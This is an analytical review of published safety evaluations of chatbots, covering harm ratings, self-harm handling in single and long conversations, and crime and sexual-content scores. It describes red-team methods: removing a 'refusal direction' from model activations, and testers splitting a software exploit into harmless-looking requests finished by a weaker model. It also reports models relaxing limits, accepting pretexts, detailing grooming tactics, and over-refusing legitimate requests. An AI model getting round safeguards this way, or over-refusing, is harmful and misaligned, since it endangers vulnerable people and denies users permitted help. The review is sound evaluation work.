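Ford and colleagues conclude that the newer GPT and Claude models became more vulnerable, because the share of ratings above "not at all harmful" rose by about 8 percentage points for each. For GPT, that conclusion depends on which ratings count as harmful. The whole rise came from responses that people rated mildly harmful, while the share rated very or extremely harmful fell by nearly 4 points. That fall is larger than the margin of error, which is at most 2.7 points if the prompts are treated as independent. For Claude, both shares rose, but the 1.2-point rise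 in very or extremely harmful ratings is within the margin of error.

The mild ratings are also the least reliable, because annotators disagreed most often over whether a response was harmless or mildly harmful. Different people rated the two generations, 17 for the older models and 12 for the newer ones, so part of the rise could have come from the second group being slightly stricter.

Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm ratings to its high refusal rates, but their counts don't support this. Claude Sonnet 3.5 refused far less often than GPT-4o and still received fewer harmful ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever gave a default refusal, and about 79% of its ratings were for other kinds of harmless responses.

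The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is good evidence against the idea that newer models are safer only because they refuse more. Refusals fell by 62 points and the most serious failures also fell, as expected if OpenAI's safe-completion training worked. This is not direct evidence of better judgement, because the study had no harmless prompts, and GPT-5 may have given cautious, diluted responses to everyone.

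OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra address that gap. OpenAI calls Astra's gains in safety and helpfulness a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, meaning that neither gain came at the other's expense. Astra is also less likely to add excessive or judgemental caveats to harmless answers. If safety and helpfulness were measured as refusal rates, $d'$ would have to rise, because changing the threshold can't raise hits and lower false alarms at the same time. OpenAI used other measures, but greater caution still can't explain the result. Neither can giving everyone vague advice, which would score badly on helpfulness.

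Better judgement is the natural explanation, but some of the gain could have other sources. A more capable model writes more helpful answers even if it is no better at spotting harm, and a model can learn to replace blunt refusals with safe alternatives without reading requests more accurately. OpenAI also built its hard cases around earlier models' failures, which favours Astra on safety.

Scoring requests in matched pairs would test judgement more directly. A pair might include a request from the woman who wants to get into her stalker's phone and one from a woman who wants to check her own phone for tracking apps. The model would get credit only if it withheld the break-in method from the first and fully helped the second. A model that refused both, helped both or gave both the same vague advice would score zero. FORTRESS already pairs its prompts, but its published scores average the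 harmful and benign versions separately.

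## Self-harm in clear requests and in long conversations

Scoring matched pairs works when one of the two requests is for something harmful, but many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide say they want to die without requesting anything, so the model has nothing to refuse. Testers have studied self-harm in more ways than any other category, using blunt requests, ambiguous disclosures, long simulated conversations and real ones. Their results show how far the gains on plain requests carry over to harder conversations and real use.

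### What a refusal leaves out

Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she can't see the point of being alive. If it replies that it can't discuss this, it may pass a test for harmful content because it gave her no harmful information, but it has left her without support. The chatbot should acknowledge what she said, ask whether she is safe, keep talking with her, and point her to a crisis line or someone she trusts. If she asks about methods, it should withhold them and still give her this support.

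Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, a benchmark from Scale AI, score the whole of such a response. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation they also settled a list of things the response should do, revising a model's first draft heavily. Each item $i$ has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 20. Three AI judges vote on whether the response meets it, with $\ell_i=1$ for yes and 0 for no, and the score is the share of the weight that the response earns:

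$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The median of 25 models scored 71.4% and the best 88.4%. The scores for separate parts of the response differ much more:

| Part of the response | Median model | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognises the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Points to practical help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
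| Calms the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

An ordinary safe-response rate measures roughly what the second row covers, where models have little room to improve. A developer could therefore double its model's ability to calm a crisis and barely change that rate.

Even when a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, 35.3% of the time it missed at least one step toward help that the clinicians had specified. In 18% of these incomplete responses, or about 6% of all fully recognised crises, the final message offered no route to another person.

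Newer versions did not always score higher. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%, mostly because it failed to detect the crisis, and the company's much newer Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%. But Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9%, lower than version 1.2.

### Switching off refusal inside a model

If refusing can fail someone in distress, a developer might try to train a model not to refuse. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model refuses less. They gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts, nearly half of them from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. One AI judge classified whether each response was a refusal, including bare referrals and generic non-answers. Another checked each response for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving wrong information or agreeing with a harmful belief,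 and labeled it risky if it had at least one.

Refusal and risk were only loosely related. Phi-4-mini refused most often, in 21% to 28% of cases depending on the set of posts, and 49% of its responses to the Reddit posts were risky. Gemma-3-27B, which seldom refused, gave risky responses to 52% of the same posts. Responses were risky mainly because they overlooked what the person had written, though refusals also added to the risk.

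The researchers then told the models which signs of suicidal thinking each post contained. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of the Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its risky responses rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. A protocol written with clinicians worked far better. It gave the models instructions for acknowledging the person, checking their immediate safety and connecting them with support. It significantly reduced risk in 22 of 24 comparisons and also reduced refusals in the models that refused most.

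To find out whether refusal itself was the problem, Goel and colleagues intervened inside two models. They ran each model on ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, none of them about suicide, and averaged its internal activations $h$ for each group. The difference between the averages is a direction $d$ that tracks refusal:

$$d=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Scaling $d$ to length 1 gives $\hat d$. Removing that component from the activations at every layer suppresses refusal:

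$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

These are Phi-4-mini's results on Reddit posts. The researchers deliberately included every post the model had refused earlier, so its refusal rate starts higher than usual.

| Condition | Refuses | Mentions the risk of suicide or self-harm | Risky responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
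| Random direction removed, as a control | 31.4% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Clinicians' protocol | 1.7% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Protocol, with the refusal signal partly restored | 10.5% | 99.8% | 3.7% |

Removing the refusal direction roughly halved refusals and made the responses worse. Llama-3.1-8B almost stopped refusing, and its share of risky responses rose from 48% to 72%. A better response has to replace the refusal, and the clinicians' protocol provided one. When the researchers restored some of the refusal signal with the protocol in place, Phi-4-mini refused more often, but its responses stayed nearly as safe.

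The intervention also shows that these models refuse people in distress partly because of the same internal signal that makes them refuse harmful instructions. Safety training that strengthens refusal in general could therefore make a model turn away more people who need support.

The protocol probably looks somewhat more effective than it is, because the same team developed it and adapted the checklist of faults, and the protocol and checklist overlap. Most of the eight models are also small, and all were tested on single posts rather than conversations. The finding that fewer refusals can come with more risk is better supported, since it appeared both when the researchers labelled the posts and when they altered the models.

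### GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the same prompts

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted outside OpenAI, compared three successive ChatGPT models on four published tests, using both blunt and ambiguous prompts. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which sells Ash, a mental health chatbot that was also in the comparison.

One set of prompts came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers had posed as 13-year-olds. Education Week (2025) reported that the group sent ChatGPT 20 prompts on each of three subjects, one of them self-harm and suicide, and judged more than half of the 1,200 responses harmful. Another set was the 30 questions about suicide that Cantor and colleagues used to compare apps with APIs.

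| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly unsafe requests: appropriate responses | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Campaign group's self-harm prompts: harmful responses | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Same prompts, adding that it is for a presentation | 13% | 54% | 23% |
| High-risk suicide questions: direct responses | 34% | 79% | 56% |

The three models look equally safe in the first row, but on the campaign group's prompts, harmful responses nearly quadrupled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then fell by about a third with GPT-5.2. The models also scored near 100% on a test that pressures them over several turns to give information about methods, so extra turns alone don't make a test hard.

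OpenAI found no such collapse in its own tests for the GPT-5.1 release. The score on self-harm intent was 0.893 for the October version of GPT-5 Instant and 0.909 for GPT-5.1 Instant. For the two Thinking models it was 0.959 and 0.958. Stamatis and colleagues reached the models through the API, possibly with different reasoning settings, and the campaign group's definition of harm may be broader than OpenAI's policy. The 32-point rise also depends on very few prompts. Each of the 20 self-harm prompts is worth 5 points, so a rise of that size requires only six or seven of them to switch from safe to harmful responses.

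The order of the three models is more credible than the size of the gaps, because the suicide questions gave the same order. Slingshot's commercial interest is also a weaker objection here, because the company gains if Ash beats all of OpenAI's models, but not if GPT-5.1 in particular does worse than GPT-5.

The interest matters more for Ash's own result, which was a harmful response to only 0.4% of the self-harm prompts. Ash also responded directly to just 5% of the suicide questions that clinicians rated as very low risk, while all three OpenAI models responded directly to all of them. Some of Ash's apparent safety probably comes from a general reluctance to answer.

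Other testers have found the same contrast between obvious and subtle signs of risk. Researchers at Northeastern University told Northeastern Global News that most of the eight chatbots they tested resisted repeated attempts to bypass their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that four chatbots handled explicit suicide content better but rates them unsafe across the wider range of teenagers' mental health conditions. According to GeekWire, the startup mpathic, which has a commercial interest in this kind of testing, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with obvious signs and less well with early, subtle ones.

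### Transluce's simulated users

Transluce's August 2026 evaluation is the largest independent comparison over time. It covers 77 model variants from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026. It uses 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce made these users more realistic with anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic drew from their users' chats.

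AI judges scored every conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined and validated with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven have well-understood effects on people in crisis. The other seven, which Transluce identified during the evaluation, are more exploratory. Transluce checked the simulated users and the judges using human labels, automated diagnostics and the anonymised data on real traffic.

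The evaluation includes more than 50,000 conversations and a million messages. This averages about 650 conversations per variant, or four per profile, with about 20 messages in each conversation. If a variant never encouraged suicide in 650 independent conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. The actual upper bound is higher because conversations with the same profile resemble one another and only some profiles involve suicidal thoughts.

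Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected people with human support much more often than earlier models did. The newest models also reinforced delusions and mania far less often, in about 2% to 36% of conversations depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Changes in the test can't easily explain these trends, because Transluce used the same profiles for old and new models. It also had no new release of its own to promote. The results for the exploratory behaviours may even make newer models look worse, if Transluce noticed those behaviours because newer models still showed them.

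Many of those remaining faults arise when the model treats the user's situation as a task. An example is the request from the man who found a new home for his dog and then asked for help wording a letter to his sister. Transluce found that recent models still help with creative writing about suicide when the details suggest that the story is about the user. In the few cases where they gave practical help with preparing for death, they tended to help with writing, such as a farewell note. Axios' *Study*, a news report on the evaluation, reports that Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said models are not good at detecting the distress and "they'll still help with the task".

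A letter to a sister is not dangerous in itself, and novelists write about suicide, so graders who look only for forbidden information would pass most of these responses. To catch the failure, they have to judge whether the rest of the conversation should have changed how the model responded.

Transluce also found more responses that combine help and harm. For example, a model may urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note anyway. That is better than writing it with no sign of concern, as older models often did. But the response would be a success in a count of crisis-line referrals and a failure under a strict safe-response rate, so the two measures can move in opposite directions as models improve.

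### When in a conversation the response fails

An average over a whole conversation can hide a dangerous stretch in the middle. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, therefore scored each of the ten replies in a conversation separately. They wrote 14 scripted conversations and ran each one five times on each of three models (GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini), which produced 2,100 replies. An automated system scored each reply from 1 to 10.

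GPT-4o scored as low as 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns of one conversation, when a child first disclosed self-harm. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. The gap was much smaller on average across all 14 conversations, with GPT-4o at 8.41 and GPT-5-mini at 9.20. Early detection matters because a person may leave after two or three messages.

The score for safety of advice, by contrast, fell from 9.70 for GPT-4o to 9.28 for GPT-5-mini. The newer model detected danger sooner but was also more likely to give advice that, under the scoring system, should come only from professionals. Keeman and Keeman, who work for the company Keido Labs, tested only two conversations with an explicit crisis, and GPT-5-mini is a small model rather than GPT-4o's direct replacement. The earlier detection is still consistent with Transluce's finding that newer models are better at recognising obvious crises.

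Longer conversations are probably harder for models, though the evidence is inconclusive. On DistressBench, models averaged 74.2% on single exchanges and 68.5% on conversations of about three user messages. The two sets contain different scenarios, so length may not explain the difference. Rein and colleagues tried to find where conversations went wrong by having clinicians label each turn, but the labels weren't reliable enough to use.

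Testers also tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite misbehave in 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each. Eighteen contained at least one violation. The most common was flattering agreement with the user, in 15 conversations, followed by fostering emotional dependence and reinforcing psychosis, in 10 each. The model does well on ordinary single-message refusal tests, so these results show that a good score on such tests gives little assurance of safe behavior under sustained pressure. The rate of 18 in 20 doesn't apply to long conversations in general, because it comes from determined testers and one small model.

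*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study of long chats with ChatGPT models, found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall, but only GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. This is another reason to record when referrals occur.

### OpenAI's simulations and its live tests

OpenAI also tests long conversations with simulated users, and the results for its August 2026 release conflict with what it saw among real users. In the simulated self-harm conversations, the failure rate fell from 18.4% of messages with GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.3% with the June update to GPT-5.5 Instant, then rose to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol kept the earlier gains in fixed conversations, and its trial with real users showed no matching increase in failures. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate the disparity.

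The June version may have scored better than it should have by chance. OpenAI compared both new models, Sol and Luna, with that same June result, so a lucky run would make them both appear to have regressed even if they hadn't. The June version did improve, since its failures in fixed conversations also halved, but its failures in the simulated test fell much more steeply.

Besides luck, tuning to the test could make the June score misleading. OpenAI writes that these simulations "have enabled continued improvements in safety performance", so it may have used them to guide the June update. If so, the June model could have learned to handle the simulated user's particular habits, and Sol might have lost a skill that helped on the test but made little difference to real people.

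ChatGPT also differs from the tested setup because it adds system-level safeguards and lets paying users choose more reasoning than the lowest setting that OpenAI used for its safety tests. Either difference could prevent or correct failures that the model would otherwise make.

It's also possible that Sol really is worse, but only with the few users who push as hard as the simulated ones. Sol and Luna also scored slightly lower than the June version on the simulated tests of mental health and emotional reliance. Those drops weren't significant for Sol, but they are consistent with a slight weakening under sustained pressure.

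A live test could easily miss such a change. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, ChatGPT's roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025 would include about 1.3 million people having such conversations each week. But an experiment with a million users on each model would include only about 1,500 of them per model in a given week.

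If the share of these people who received a bad response tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, the count would rise from about 50 to 149, and OpenAI would surely notice. But if the share tripled only among the 5% who pushed hardest, there would be 75 such people for each model, and the count among them would rise from about 2 to 7. Two equally safe models would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time by chance.

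OpenAI's live result is therefore good evidence against a large, general decline, if the experiment was big enough and OpenAI's graders could find the failures. It is weak evidence about the rare, persistent users the simulation was designed to represent, so both results could be correct.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the next release, did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety tests, and it made clear gains where users only hint at their intent. This doesn't show whether Astra matched the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored higher than Sol in simulated self-harm conversations. If Astra only equaled Sol's 0.901 on that test, it would still be 6.6 points below the June version. Astra also improved on self-harm among users under 18, but OpenAI ran that test with its protections for teenagers in place, so those protections may explain part of the improvement.

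### Failures in real conversations

Clinicians can look for rare failures by reading real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. An AI judge flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of those, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed a risk in 80, and Ash had given crisis resources anyway in 77 of these.

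Stamatis and colleagues report the three failures as 0.38% of the 800 flagged conversations. The same three failures are 3.8% of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed. The second rate is a better measure of how the model behaves when nothing else catches the problem.

They also had clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's marks, to catch cases the judge had missed. Six of the 600 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude from this that failures occur in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But among people at risk, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%.

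Some people at risk are hard for any system to detect. One Ash user had invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars, and colours stood for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not trigger.

Comparing two releases this way would take far more reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 3.3% to 9.9%, a tester would need about 220 conversations with people at risk for each model. If 1% of conversations involve someone at risk, as in the random sample from Ash, clinicians would have to read about 22,000 conversations per model. They would have to read many more for a general chatbot, because a smaller share of its users come to talk about their mental health.

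## Sexual crime and non-violent crime

Model capability may explain less of the gains on crime than of the gains on self-harm. A flat refusal is a good response to a fraudster, who should get nothing useful, but it can fail a suicidal person, who needs support. People also have more reason to lie about a crime. Someone who asks how to get into their stalker's phone may be telling the truth, or may be the stalker posing as the victim. A more capable model understands a conversation better, but it can't detect a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

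### OpenAI's scores on non-violent crime

In its May 2026 card, OpenAI ran four successive Instant models on the same difficult conversations about non-violent crime. The rounded scores fit a set of 300 conversations, which gives these approximate failure counts:

| Model | Score | Failures in 300 | Change from the previous model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.907 | 28 | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.947 | 16 | +4.0 ± 4.2 |
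| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.927 | 22 | −2.0 ± 3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.957 | 13 | +3.0 ± 3.7 |

No change from one model to the next is larger than its margin of error, so each could be due to chance. The total rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 is 5.0 points, with a margin of error of 4.0 points. Four equally safe models would produce a spread this wide about 7% of the time. These margins treat the four runs as separate samples.

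The safety scores don't follow capability either, at least as measured by HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' use of AI, where the four models scored 37.6, 35.7, 32.9 and 38.4. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower on that test than GPT-5.1 Instant but had higher safety scores for crime.

The August 2026 card gives clearer evidence of improvement. OpenAI reports a score of 0.934 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.997 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 20 failures against one. That difference is statistically significant regardless of how many conversations both models failed. About nine of the 19 avoided failures came from in-place updates to GPT-5.5 Instant.

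In its July 2026 card, OpenAI scored seven of its reasoning models, from GPT-5.1 Thinking to the GPT-5.6 family, and all fell between 0.987 and 1.000, leaving little room for improvement. The best and worst models differ by at most four failures in about 300, so the table shows no trend.

GPT-5.1 Thinking scores 0.860 on non-violent crime in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) but 0.990 in the July card, so the older table's scores can't be combined with the July ones.

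Within the older table alone, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.700, 16.5 points below GPT-5 Thinking, which is consistent with the view that models respond more safely when they reason about policy. The October update to GPT-5 Instant closed nearly two-thirds of that gap. GPT-5.1 Instant then came within a point of GPT-5.1 Thinking, which may be because OpenAI had given it the ability to decide when to think before responding. The October update came before that change, so better training can apparently produce much of the safety gain that reasoning does here.

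Later releases have little room to improve their scores on this test. In *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that gore was the only category in GPT-6 Astra's results not yet saturated.

### Fable 5.1 and illegal drugs

Within non-violent crime, illegal drugs are the closest category to self-harm, because the person asking is often the one most at risk. Claude Fable 5.1 trailed Claude Opus 5 by 1.67 points on single requests without a system prompt. Anthropic attributes most of that gap to illegal drugs, and smaller shares to disordered eating and targeted violence.

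If the test's 16 policy areas have equal numbers of prompts, each counts for a sixteenth of the overall rate. For drugs to account for "most" of the gap, or at least 0.84 points, the drugs score would have to be at least 13 points lower than Opus 5's ($16\times0.84\approx13$). To account for the entire gap, it would have to be about 27 points lower.

Fable 5.1's margin of error implies a sample of about 3,600 responses, or roughly 230 per area, so the shortfall on drugs is only 30 to 60 extra flagged responses.

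In many of those responses, Fable 5.1 refused the explicit request but added practical safety advice, which Anthropic's deliberately strict grader flags. If, for example, the grader flagged 60 of the 230 drug responses and half of those contained only safety advice, a more lenient grader would pass 30 of them. Fable 5.1's score on drugs would then rise from 74% to 87%, and its overall rate from 94.67% to about 95.5%, which would close half the gap with Opus 5. But Opus 5 would also gain if it gave similar advice, so strict grading widens the gap only to the extent that Fable 5.1 gives such advice more often.

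Which grader is right depends on the request. Advice on clean needles protects someone who is going to inject anyway, which is why drug services give it. The same mix of refusal and detail would be much harder to defend in a response about making drugs for sale. A single score for "illegal substances" covers both, so the 13-point estimate can't show how much help Fable 5.1 would give someone making drugs to sell.

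The model's results in long conversations are more worrying for crimes with a victim. Without a system prompt, it did worse than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, on tracking and surveillance, which covers the stalker's phone. Across several subjects, Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It also seemed somewhat more likely to accept an academic or historical pretext, and a user with a cover story could exploit all of these weaknesses.

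### Fraud and hacking by agents

Suppose a man asks an AI agent to email a fake refund notice to 300 pensioners. The agent sends 50 and then tells him it can't continue because this looks like fraud. A grader that read only the final message would mark the response safe.

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI grades the model's actions as well as its words, and some tests give it access to connected services through ChatGPT's plugins. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful requests to agents and at avoiding harmful actions, and gives fraud and planning a violent attack as examples. These crimes are very different, so a general improvement does not necessarily mean an equal improvement on fraud.

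Hacking allows a closer comparison of words and actions, because the same card reports several kinds of test for it:

| Hacking test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats modelled on real use | 92.8% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| Agent tasks, synthetic | 97.5% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Agent tasks, partly synthetic | 96.3% | 98.5% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
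| Fixed jailbreak prompts | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the safe-response rate fell slightly in chats, moved in opposite directions in the two sets of agent tasks, and rose by more than 32 points on jailbreaks. OpenAI gives no margins of error for the first three rows, and differences of about a point may be chance. The large gain is on the kind of attack that OpenAI's robustness training was meant to resist, which is consistent with targeted work producing the gains. The prompts also favour Astra because their writers targeted older models.

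Within the GPT-6 family, Luna resisted more of these jailbreak prompts than Sol, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. Luna is smaller than Sol and less capable at hacking, so capability does not explain the jailbreak results within the family. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones.

An offender can also divide a crime into steps that each look innocent. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions they split the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a fix and a test for it, without revealing the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions ended with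 a working attack after the testers passed the material to a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps.

Every response from Fable 5.1 in those four sessions could count as safe. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, so Fable 5.1 may have added little. Still, a safe-response rate calculated one request at a time would miss this kind of misuse. Better judgement would help only if the model could see the other steps.

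### What a sexual-content score includes

The phrase "sexual content" covers requests that have little in common, and published tests divide them in different ways:

| Kind of request | Where it appears in published tests |
|---|---|
| Erotic writing about consenting adults | OpenAI's "sexual" score |
| Sexual exploitation of adults, such as trafficking or assault | MLCommons' sex-related crimes; OpenAI has no separate score |
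| Sexual material about minors, and grooming | OpenAI's "sexual/minors" score; Anthropic's child-safety tests |
| Intimate images made or shared without consent | MLCommons' sex-related crimes; one Anthropic test, together with child abuse material |

All but the first involve victims. A test within one of these rows can also merge different behaviours. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic combined its tests of grooming and of sexualising children into one. A model could get better at refusing to write sexual stories about children and worse at refusing to advise an abuser, with no change in its score on the combined test.

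These are the two sexual-content scores for the same four Instant models, with approximate failures worked out from the rounded figures:

| Model | Sexual | Failures in about 267 | Sexual/minors | Failures in about 116 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.932 | 18 | 0.924 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.940 | 16 | 0.908 | 11 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.857 | 38 | 0.845 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.806 | 52 | 0.810 | 22 |

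Both scores fell substantially, while the score on non-violent crime rose. OpenAI tests for significance only between the newest model and the one before it, so its table marks only the latest fall on sexual content as significant. The earlier fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 was larger, at 8.3 points with a margin of 5.1.

A developer who compares each new model only with the previous one can also miss a slow decline. The score for material about minors fell by 11.4 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, more than the margin of 8.6, although each step between them was within its own margin.

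Most of the decline had been reversed by the end of May. In the August card, OpenAI reports that the score for material about minors was 0.829 for GPT-5.5 Instant at launch and 0.991 after the May update. It was 0.939 after the June update, 0.922 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.966 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The six versions in that table rank in the same order on the "sexual" score, which would have a 1 in 720 chance of happening if the two scores were unrelated. They rank in a different order on non-violent crime.

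A common cause probably affects both sexual-content scores. The simplest candidate is the model's general willingness to write sexual material. If so, the "sexual/minors" score partly measures that willingness, as well as how the model treats people who want to harm children. OpenAI may also have trained on both categories at once. Neither explanation requires a change in capability.

The reasoning models' scores moved the other way. In the July card, OpenAI scores GPT-5.1 Thinking at 0.916 on material about minors and GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.973, a rise just inside its margin of error. OpenAI's models can therefore appear to be getting safer or less safe on the same categories, depending on the product line.

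People also disagree about whether a lower "sexual" score is bad. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce slightly more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 in ordinary use, and Mowshowitz commented that this was "probably better" on the margin. The forecast does not separate erotica, for which that opinion is reasonable, from exploitation or non-consensual images, for which it would be alarming.

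### Child safety in single requests and long conversations

Anthropic's child-safety results show a large difference between single requests and conversations in which a simulated user pushes for harmful help:

| Model | Single requests, API | Conversations, API | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | 89% ± 5 | Not available there |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 88% ± 5 | 98% ± 2 |
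| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 88% ± 3 | 96% ± 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 86% ± 4 | 99% ± 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.90% | 84% ± 6 | 100% |

Scores on the single-request test are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Scores on the conversation test leave room for improvement but don't show a reliable change between models. Fable 5.1 scored 5 points below Mythos 5, but the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points. Fable 5.1's result implies a sample of about 140 conversations. If the claude.ai run was the same size, its perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%.

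According to Anthropic's reviewers, the model reliably refused openly abusive requests and often told users where to report abuse or get support. Its failures occurred when users claimed an academic or protective purpose. In some of those conversations, the model described grooming tactics in operational detail. Anthropic argues that these descriptions give an abuser no meaningful advantage because guides for protecting children contain the same information.

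That argument has some force, since parents and teachers need to know how grooming works, and excessive refusals would keep that information from them. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless child-safety requests through the API. But MLCommons' rules forbid assembling freely available facts into a plan of action, so the same responses could fail under them. As with drugs, the measured rate depends on how evaluators treat information that can be used either to prevent harm or to cause it.

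Anthropic also tested whether the model would help build, automate or scale systems for producing or distributing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The model did about as well as Mythos 5. A small number of responses gave some technical help under limited conditions, and production safeguards, including filters built to catch hacking, made this rarer. Anthropic describes the result without giving a rate, so later models will be hard to compare with this one.

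### Laws on abuse material

Refusals are easier to test in Claude than in an image generator because Claude produces only text. In the UK it is an offence to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. A tester who asked a model for such an image to see whether it would refuse could commit that offence if the safeguard failed. Testers of image generators therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a filter blocks a request before the model generates anything.

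In England and Wales it is an offence to possess even written guidance on sexually abusing children, though people with a legitimate reason have a defence. These laws also limit what testers can publish. Transluce could release its transcripts of conversations about suicide so that others could check its scoring, but nobody could safely publish a model's worst responses about child abuse.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would create an exemption for authorised testing. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for abuse material, and to check protections against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The exemption would apply only once it was in force, and only to organisations ministers had authorised. A university team or small testing company without authorisation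 would still face the existing legal risk.

### Independent evidence on crime

Most of the figures above come from the companies that built the models. The main outside figure for sexual crime comes from Li and colleagues, who found that models did not comply in 92% of responses to requests about sex-related crime, compared with 95% for violent crime. They tested 16 models on 200 prompts across 14 categories, with at least ten prompts in each, so an average category has about 14 prompts and 224 responses.

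If the 224 responses were independent, the margin of error on 92% would be 3.6 points. But a prompt that gets an unsafe response from one model is likely to get one from others. With a correlation of 0.3 between responses to the same prompt, the 224 responses would carry about as much information as 41 independent ones. The margin would then be about 8 points, much larger than the difference between the rates for sexual and violent crime.

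Grading error also matters. The AI grader agreed with people's labels of full, partial or no compliance in 95 of 100 test cases. A 5% error rate is large compared with the 8% of responses counted as full or partial compliance.

The researchers also kept only prompts that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe. This favours requests that a filter can recognise as dangerous, so the 92% figure is probably more accurate for blunt requests than for disguised ones.

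Li and colleagues found that models refuse requests about sexual crime differently from requests about self-harm. Models refused sexual and violent requests most explicitly and were least likely to offer substitute help with them. Even so, 23% of refusals about sex-related crime expressed empathy or concern, compared with 8% for hate. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 refused a request for abuse material and gave the number of a confidential helpline for people attracted to children. Li and colleagues worry that such concern can come across as condemnation, but they did not test how people react to it. A referral to a prevention service may be the most useful thing a refusal can offer someone who has not yet offended.

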